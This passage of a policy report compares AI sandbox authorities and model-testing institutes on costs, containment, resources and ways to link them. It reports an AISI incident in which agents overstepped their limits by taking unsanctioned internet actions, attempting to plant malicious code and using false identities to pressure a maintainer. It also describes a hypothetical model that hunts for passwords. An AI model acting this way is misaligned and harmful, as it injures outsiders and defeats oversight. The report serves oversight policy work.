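- Staff cost as much as they would at CAISI, although a European regulator may pay less.
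- The authority already has the simulated network, the computers that host it and secure premises.

Using the model accounts for less than 5% of the total cost. Even if the price per token were ten times higher, the model would cost $42,500, less than half as much as the staff. Compute is a similarly small part of IFP's budget, at 8% of the cost of staff and their overheads.

A full evaluation needs more than one test. AISI has 96 short hacking tasks and normally gives a model five attempts at each, for a total of 480. In the March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. All 480 attempts would cost about $4,800 at the average price and less than $28,800 at the maximum. Mythos Preview would probably cost more to test than the models in that study.

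Computing costs may also grow quickly as tasks get longer. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. At the price assumed here, ten attempts with a budget of five billion tokens each would cost $212,500, more than twice the cost of the whole example.

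The budgets of most sandbox authorities are unknown, so this comparison is hypothetical. A sandbox with five staff, each costing $350,000 a year, would have a budget of $1.75 million. One test like the one above would use about 5% of it. Ten such tests a year would use 55% and keep three of the five people busy for 200 of their 230 working days. The sandbox could run an occasional test, but it would have little time left for participants if it tried to keep up with every major model. It would also have to build or borrow the tests, and IFP's minimal version of CAISI has a budget about 15 times the sandbox's.

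Some governments may not have to pay the list price. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised £200 million in credits for their models to a planned British biological security laboratory, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*. Credits would save a sandbox authority little in this example, because they do not cover staff. Accepting them would also make the authority depend on a developer whose model it was judging, and Anthropic's promise of compute may put CAISI in the same position.

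An authority could gain experience cheaply by testing open-weight models. At AISI's prices, ten 100-million-token attempts would cost about $460 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and about $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The authority would need no permission and could repeat the tests whenever it liked. These two models performed about as well on AISI's hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so staff would be practising on models close to the frontier.

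### Keeping a model inside the test

Containment became a practical problem for AISI in the summer of 2026. Its August *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

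Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen again, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

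AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also points out that they did not break out of a closed environment. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

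The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. Nobody had been monitoring the agents live, and AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring that can block an action. It also wants evaluators to limit in advance what a model could do if it ignored its instructions.

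A sandbox authority cannot simply copy these measures for a trial in real conditions, because the product has to deal with real people. It can still require the company to restrict what the product can access. An agent that books travel, for instance, may need a payment account and a few airline websites, but it does not need to open new email accounts. The company could also have a person approve any unusual action, and it could keep a log that officials can read during the trial.

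The usual sandbox safeguards, such as refunds and warnings, are for customers who use the product on trial. They would have done little for the software maintainer whom the agent targeted in AISI's test, who was not a customer and had not agreed to take part. A sandbox plan for an AI agent should therefore cover harm to outsiders and specify who will contact them.

An exit plan also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. AISI has its own security team and still took up to three days to notice. A regulator that relies on the company's progress reports would probably take longer, unless the company was monitoring the agent and reported the problem at once.

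This does not mean that sandbox trials are likely to go wrong in the same way. Most products keep their filters on and have narrower tasks, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The risk is greatest for agents with broad internet access and a difficult goal, so an authority should check for both before the trial starts, whatever the product is for.

### What each authority has

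The table shows what is known about each authority's resources. "Unknown" means there is no reliable public figure for the sandbox or testing programme itself.

| Authority | Staff | Budget | Model access | Compute | Power to compel model access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National sandbox authorities in the EU | Unknown; no legal minimum | Unknown | What the participant can show them | No duty to supply any | None in the sandbox articles |
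| FCA's Supercharged Sandbox | Unknown | Unknown | Claude, as a tool for participants | NVIDIA's, for participants; amount unknown | None in the programme's terms |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Unknown | Unknown | Private testers examine the application | None supplied | None |
| OSTP, under the SANDBOX Act | Unknown | Unknown | The applicant's description and trial records | None planned | None over the model |
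| UK AI Growth Lab | Unknown | Unknown | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| AISI | About 100 | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised | Often before release, with filters off | Enough for repeated runs of 100 million tokens; total unknown | None |
| CAISI | Unknown | $10–15 million a year | Often with safeguards off, sometimes before release | Unknown; Anthropic has promised some | None of its own |
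| AI Office | 38 posts added in 2026; number of testers unknown | Unknown | On request under Article 92 | Unknown; can hire contractors | Yes, mainly for models on the market |

Mint's *AI oversight* and the Associated Press both put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. IFP puts it at about $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's estimate for the minimal version.

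AISI has the most testing experience of the eight bodies but no legal power. The AI Office has legal power, but it is not known how many testers it has. The sandbox authorities lack legal power and, as far as anyone can tell, also lack the testers.

### Does a sandbox authority need to test models?

Sandbox authorities need to judge how a product works in use, which for many products takes far fewer resources than a frontier evaluation. The test of Changi General Hospital's summaries took about 30 hours of work and found errors that mattered for patients. AISI's own research suggests that products that answer questions need less compute to test. On HealthBench, every model reached its best score within the usual token budget, probably because extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. A regulator testing a health chatbot would therefore gain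 little from using 100 million tokens.

A regulator may also care less about a model's best performance at any price than about its performance within a set budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on security tasks at fixed cost levels, since each step an agent takes in real use costs money. A bank that will spend 50 cents on each customer query needs to know how its assistant performs at that cost.

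The reply is weaker for agents that can run code or act on the internet. Suppose a company wants to try an agent that manages its customers' computer systems. Ordinary tasks would show whether the agent installs updates correctly, but they might never show that it can break into a neighbouring network, or that it sometimes tries to when it gets stuck. The regulator needs that information to decide what the agent may access during the trial, but does not need to produce it itself.

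A sandbox authority could pay another body to evaluate a frontier model. American agencies can already pay CAISI for evaluation work under the Economy Act, according to IFP. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a proposal for the Defense Department to designate government-funded research centres as outside assessors. Candidates such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have worked on AI and cybersecurity before.

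Borrowing is also becoming easier. On 30 November 2026 Burnham offered AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, provides a free, open set of simulated networks for testing how well AI systems can attack. It reports that results varied a lot from run to run, so a borrower would have to repeat each test and pay for the repeats.

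A regulator that borrows tools still needs the developer to give it access to the model. A developer that lets AISI test a version without filters has not agreed to let a Spanish or Singaporean regulator do the same. The regulator could use whatever findings AISI is willing to share, but these may describe an older version of the model than the one in the product.

Genicot warns that close ties between regulators and testing facilities could also create conflicts of interest. He suggests giving companies one point of contact with separate channels for legal compliance and technical help.

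Even an authority that buys or borrows every evaluation needs a few staff who can tell a good one from a bad one. If an evaluator reports that a model failed a hacking test, these staff should ask which version was tested, whether its filters were on, how many attempts it had and how many tokens it could use on each. They should also ask whether its score was still rising when the test ended. AISI wants evaluators to publish such limits routinely, but not all of them do. Two or three engineers could learn to ask these questions, and most sandbox authorities could afford them much more easily than their own testing institute.

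## Ways to merge or connect the two mechanisms

Most sandbox authorities cannot test frontier models themselves, and testing institutes seldom look at the finished products that companies build on them. Governments could connect the two mechanisms by giving legal relief to developers that accept testing, testing each model before a sandbox tries out the products built on it, letting regulators borrow an institute's staff and tools, or making testing compulsory. Some American proposals combine several of these approaches.

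### Legal relief in return for testing

OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership in its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan. Companies would give the federal government access to their technology in exchange for relief from state AI laws. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year.

The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned version of the institute now called CAISI. Companies would deal with one office instead of many agencies, and could use a sandbox and testing facilities on secure federal premises. They would also get classified information about threats, protection for the information they share and an easier route to government contracts. Start-ups would have their own sandbox, with protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models.

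The government has since obtained much of this access through CAISI's voluntary agreements, without granting the exemptions. That weakens the case for offering developers exemptions in exchange for access.

The relief is also hard to deliver because, as OpenAI acknowledged, only Congress can override state laws. A package of House bills from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would do so. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that their draft would block for three years any state laws on how companies build AI models. One bill in the package, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations, which are government-licensed private auditors. By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor.

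The exchange is flawed because a test and a state law may protect people from different things. Trahan's office said the package would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. An author could not learn from a CAISI test of hacking ability whether a developer had trained its model on her books.

Congress could answer this by limiting the relief to duties that a test makes redundant. A developer that gave CAISI a full assessment of cyber risks, for example, would not have to prepare a different one for each state. It would lose the exemption if it stopped cooperating. This exchange would be fairer but worth less to the developer.

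California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, offers far less relief. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate expert AI auditors as independent verification organisations, and it has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Hiring one of these auditors is voluntary and gives a company no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

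The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, includes among its amendments a clause that lets a developer present an audit as evidence that it took care. An injured person can still win the case, and might use the audit to show that the developer knew about a weakness.

An audit under the law also differs from a frontier evaluation because it examines the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows its own testing procedure without measuring what the model can do.

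### When a developer would accept the exchange

A voluntary exchange attracts a developer only if the relief is worth more than the testing is likely to cost. Let R be the value of the relief, T the cost of taking part in the test, p the chance of a bad finding and L the loss that such a finding would cause. The developer joins if

R > T + p × L

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

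| | Start-up with a hospital product | Frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of relief (R) | $2 million | $5 million |
| Cost of testing (T) | $0.2 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a bad finding (p) | 20% | 10% |
| Loss from a bad finding (L) | $3 million | $500 million |
| Expected cost (T + p × L) | $0.8 million | $51 million |
| Decision | Joins | Stays out |

Relief could let the start-up sell its product months earlier, and a bad finding would mean redesigning one product. Working with a regulator may also reassure its investors, a benefit listed in *Learning from Practice* (2025), a study of sandboxes by the data policy think tank CIPL. Relief saves the frontier developer some legal work in the states, but a bad finding could delay its main product for weeks while its rivals keep selling theirs.

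Each company would accept a chance of a bad finding of up to (R − T) / L, which is 60% for the start-up and 0.8% for the frontier developer. A frontier developer that privately estimated the chance at 0.5% would therefore join and one that estimated it at 10% would not, so the exchange would attract the models that least need testing.

Giving the tester power to block a release would make this worse in a voluntary scheme, because it would increase L.

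Yet frontier developers do volunteer for testing, so the calculation leaves something out. They get expert advice and goodwill, and since the export controls of June 2026 they may hope to avoid a similar order. L may also be smaller than it looks. If a flaw would cause a $600 million scandal after release, finding it earlier is worth a $500 million delay.

Governments can also reduce L without waiving any rules. According to CIPL, companies' reasons for hesitating to enter sandboxes include exposure to enforcement, leaks of commercial secrets and bad publicity. A government could promise confidentiality and give a developer time to fix a flaw before anyone announces it. Both measures would put the public at less risk than an exemption from the law.

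### Testing the model first and the product afterwards

In a second design, the two bodies keep their current roles but work in sequence. An institute tests the model before release, and a sandbox then tries out a product built on it.

Parts of this idea appear in existing proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that, for sensitive uses, federal agencies buy only products whose underlying frontier model has had a recognised safety evaluation. CIPL distinguishes testbeds, technical programmes often used early in development, from sandboxes, which suit products ready for a trial in a real market.

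In this invented example, a company wants to sell hospitals a triage assistant. The assistant questions patients when they arrive at the emergency department, reads their records and recommends how urgently each one needs care. The company plans to build it on a new frontier model that comes out in April.

In March, a government institute tests the model for four weeks with its filters off. The institute checks the model for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, and observes how it behaves with software tools. In simulated office work, the model sometimes searches for another employee's password when it lacks permission to open a file. The developer reduces this behaviour before release but cannot eliminate it.

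After the release, the company builds the assistant and tests it on old patient records. Suppose 2% of patients are emergencies, so 1,000 records contain about 20. If the assistant misses one emergency in 20, there is still a 36% chance that it catches all 20 in the sample (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the company needs 59 emergencies. That would take about 2,950 randomly sampled records, so it is better to collect emergency cases deliberately.

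The assistant then enters a sandbox for a six-month trial in one hospital. At first a nurse assesses each patient before seeing the assistant's advice, which shows how often the two disagree. Later the nurses see the advice first, so the sandbox authority can find out whether they start accepting advice they should reject.

| Stage | What it could detect | What it would probably miss | Evidence to pass on |
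| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institute's test of the model | Dangerous knowledge, weak safeguards, the search for passwords | Errors in judging patients | Version tested, limits of the test, recommended restrictions |
| Company's test on old records | Missed emergencies, worse advice for some groups of patients | How nurses react to the advice | Error rates and the set of test cases |
| Sandbox trial in a hospital | Nurses' overreliance, confusing questions, delays | Rare errors and abilities that triage never calls for | Incidents and logs without patients' names |

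Given the institute's finding about passwords, the sandbox authority could require that the assistant read only the current patient's record and have no access to other hospital systems. Without that warning, the hospital might have given the assistant an ordinary staff account, and a six-month trial with routine patients might never have exposed the danger.

Information from the sandbox can also help the institute test models. If the hospital's logs show the assistant trying to open other patients' records, the institute can recreate the situation and check whether other models do the same.

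Under this design, hospitals may mistake a government test for government approval. A salesperson could truthfully say that a government body tested the model, even though the institute has not measured whether the assistant recognises a heart attack. The institute's note to the authority should therefore list what it did not test, and the company should have to show that list to buyers. This would not stop every misleading sales pitch, but a hospital's own specialists could check the pitch against the list.

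### What evidence can pass between the two bodies

The institute may be unable to share its test results with the sandbox authority, because tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking can involve classified material, and the staff of a sandbox authority such as a health regulator may have no security clearance.

This problem exists even within one government. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's paper of the same name, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) notes that CAISI lacks workable arrangements for receiving classified data from other agencies. She thinks sharing this material may be much harder than gathering it. A sandbox authority would be one step further from the agencies that hold the data.

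For many products, the authority needs to know only the practical consequences of a finding. In the triage example, it needs to know that the assistant should not have a staff account, but not the prompts that led the model to look for passwords. The institute could send the authority a short unclassified form listing the model's version, the state of its filters, the areas tested and any recommended restrictions.

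The authority would have to take those restrictions on trust. It could not tell whether a warning came from one strange run or from hundreds unless the institute also reported how often the behaviour occurred and how confident it was in the result.

Commercial secrets raise a separate problem, because the information belongs to two companies. The model's developer has an agreement with the institute, and the maker of the triage assistant has one with the sandbox authority. The developer may not want a regulator to see the model's weaknesses, and the assistant's maker may not want the developer to see its results. Each agreement would need to state what the institute and the authority can share, with whom and for what purpose. If the same office runs both programmes, as the EU's AI Office may, it can share the information between them more easily, but it can also more easily use it against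 the companies.

Under SB 813, an independent verification organisation may redact parts of its annual report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. If institutes followed a similar rule, a sandbox authority would at least know that something was missing and could ask for it. Khan suggests a stronger rule for developers' own safety reports, under which a regulator would receive the complete text in confidence.

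### A test of weeks and a trial of months

The institute's test need not delay the triage assistant, because it happens before the company can buy the model. The harder problem is that the model may change before the hospital trial ends. The EU authority may take three months to accept an application, and the trial in the example lasts another six. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so a trial of that length could easily outlast the version it started with.

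The simplest response is to keep the same version for the whole trial. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the hospital might go without a security fix, and the final report might describe a model that the developer is about to withdraw.

If the hospital accepts the update, someone has to decide which tests to repeat. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another government evaluation. A bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would require a new review after a "substantial modification". Neither would be enough for the triage trial, because a minor change to the model can greatly change how the product works. For example, a new version might have the same hacking skills but ask patients fewer follow-up questions.

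The two bodies therefore need different triggers for retesting. The institute could repeat its tests when a model becomes much more capable. The company should rerun its old patient cases after every update, before the new version reaches any patient.

This comparison needs more cases than finding a first error does. If the old version misses 2 of 100 emergencies and the new one misses 6, the difference could be due to chance. With 400 emergencies and the same error rates, the old version would miss 8 and the new one 24, which would be hard to explain by chance. The company should also report the hospital trial results separately for each version, since a combined average wouldn't accurately describe either one.

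A model can also become unavailable during a trial. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, and the model stayed offline for 18 days. A sandbox plan for the triage assistant should require enough nurses on duty to assess patients without it.

### Sharing testers, tests and computers

Under the third design, a sandbox authority would turn to an institute whenever it needed a model tested or advice on testing. Several kinds of sharing already exist. CAISI uses UK AISI's Inspect software, American agencies can pay CAISI to evaluate AI for them, and participants in the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox use NVIDIA's computers.

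CIPL recommends linking national sandboxes to the EU's testing and experimentation facilities for AI, and to other EU programmes that provide expertise, infrastructure and money. It cites the Canton of Zurich's AI hub as an example of a service that combines close involvement by regulators with access to data. These facilities can help with a product such as the triage assistant, but access to data or computers does not give a regulator access to an unreleased model.

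By a rough calculation, EU countries would need far fewer specialists if they shared a testing team. The earlier cost example assumed that a test takes three specialists 20 days each, or 60 working days in total. One such test a year for each of the 27 countries would take 1,620 days. At 230 working days per person, a shared team of about seven could do it. If every country hired its own team of three, they would need 81 people.

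But the requests would not arrive evenly. If all 27 came within three months of a major release, the team would need about 28 people to finish them in that time. An institute might then have to choose between helping regulators and testing the next frontier model before its release, and it would probably choose the latter.

However, much of this demand would be for the same work. If the 27 products used only five models, five model tests would be enough. These would take 300 days of work, which seven people could do in three months. National authorities would still have to test each product themselves.

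Specialisation could reduce the work further. CIPL suggests that countries build centres of excellence in particular sectors, so one authority might become expert in medical AI and help the others. An institute could also answer short questions without running a test. The UK's data protection regulator already offers companies a similar service, answering new legal questions within 15 working days.

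Each shared copy of the test questions makes it more likely that a developer will see them. The institute could avoid this by running the tests on its own computers and sending regulators only the results.

### Keeping testers independent

A tester can come to depend on developers for money, computing power, staff or knowledge. CAISI may soon depend on Anthropic for some of its computing power. Sharing services would make such dependence more serious, because a biased institute would mislead every regulator that relied on it.

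SB 813 addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. A company may pay its auditor a reasonable market price, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must be free of the company's control. An auditor with few possible clients may still avoid offending any of them. Khan recommends rotating auditors and having someone other than the company choose them. She also questions whether private auditors are necessary when the United States has only about five frontier developers. Government staff might be able to assess so few companies sooner.

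Government testers would still need people with experience at AI companies, because few others have the skills. Khan calls for cooling-off periods and rules that keep staff off cases involving a former employer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, illustrates how few experts there are. Since finishing work on it, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves show how hard it would be to separate testers from the companies completely, though they don't show that either person was biased.

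Dependence on developers' knowledge is harder to notice. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on methods for measuring how much AI speeds up AI development. Khan accepts that CAISI needs developers' expertise, but warns that whoever defines the measurement also defines what counts as dangerous. She recommends that CAISI keep the final say, publish its methods and have independent experts check them.

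### Making testing compulsory

If the law requires testing, the government does not have to offer each developer a reason to take part. Several American proposals would require testing, but they differ on what should happen after a bad result.

OpenAI now supports compulsory testing. Under its June 2026 paper, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

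In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would apply to AI trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Energy Department would run the tests, including classified ones, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers of open-weight models would have to comply before publishing them.

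In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their models before release, to test whether the models pose cyber threats or could help someone develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

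| Proposal | Who tests | Can a bad result stop a release? | What if the government is late? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2026 paper | CAISI | No | The developer may release the model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Not by itself | The bill sets no deadline for a test |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Generally yes, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release the model after 30 days, or 60 with an extension |

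The Hawley–Blumenthal bill bans deployment if a developer refuses to take part or withholds material, but it does not require the model to pass, so it is less of a barrier than it first appears. Its force comes mainly from the access it gives the government and from fines of at least $1 million a day. In the earlier example, the relief fell $46 million short of what the frontier developer would need to volunteer. The minimum fine would reach that amount in 46 days, and the ban on sales would probably cost the developer as much sooner.

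The deadlines in the other two proposals have a serious weakness because they let developers release untested models when the agency falls behind. If an agency can test two models a month and receives five at once, three will still be untested after 30 days, and their developers could release them. A 30-day extension would give the agency time to test two more, but not the fifth. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan, the test would have the least force when CAISI was busiest. She suggests extending the deadline for a limited time or funding CAISI well enough to keep up.

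Developers reasonably want a deadline, because without one an agency could block a model by doing nothing. A longer extension for the few models with worrying early results would protect the public better than automatic release, without delaying the others.

A government could also misuse its power to block releases by targeting a company it dislikes. US senators have discussed involving the federal courts when the government wants to stop a model and giving the company a right to challenge the decision, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Involving a judge would make political misuse harder, but the judge would need enough evidence to decide the case, and some of it would probably be classified.

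Some developers would accept a stronger government power than OpenAI proposes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the government should block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

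Compulsory testing would not automatically help the sandbox authority in the triage example. Under OpenAI's plan, the authority could read the findings the developer has to publish. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the government would see much more of the model, but the formal report would go to the company and much of the testing could be classified. The authority might therefore learn more under OpenAI's plan, even though its test is weaker.

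Making the tests mandatory would not end the bargaining either, because developers can ask Congress for something in return. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety, though it opposes a blanket exemption from liability. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws years before CAISI has the methods and staff to replace them. Congress could prevent that gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests are running.

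None of the bills is close to becoming law. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since the day it was introduced and sent to committee. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that it was still unclear what form their AI policy would take. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities they would need to override his veto on their own.
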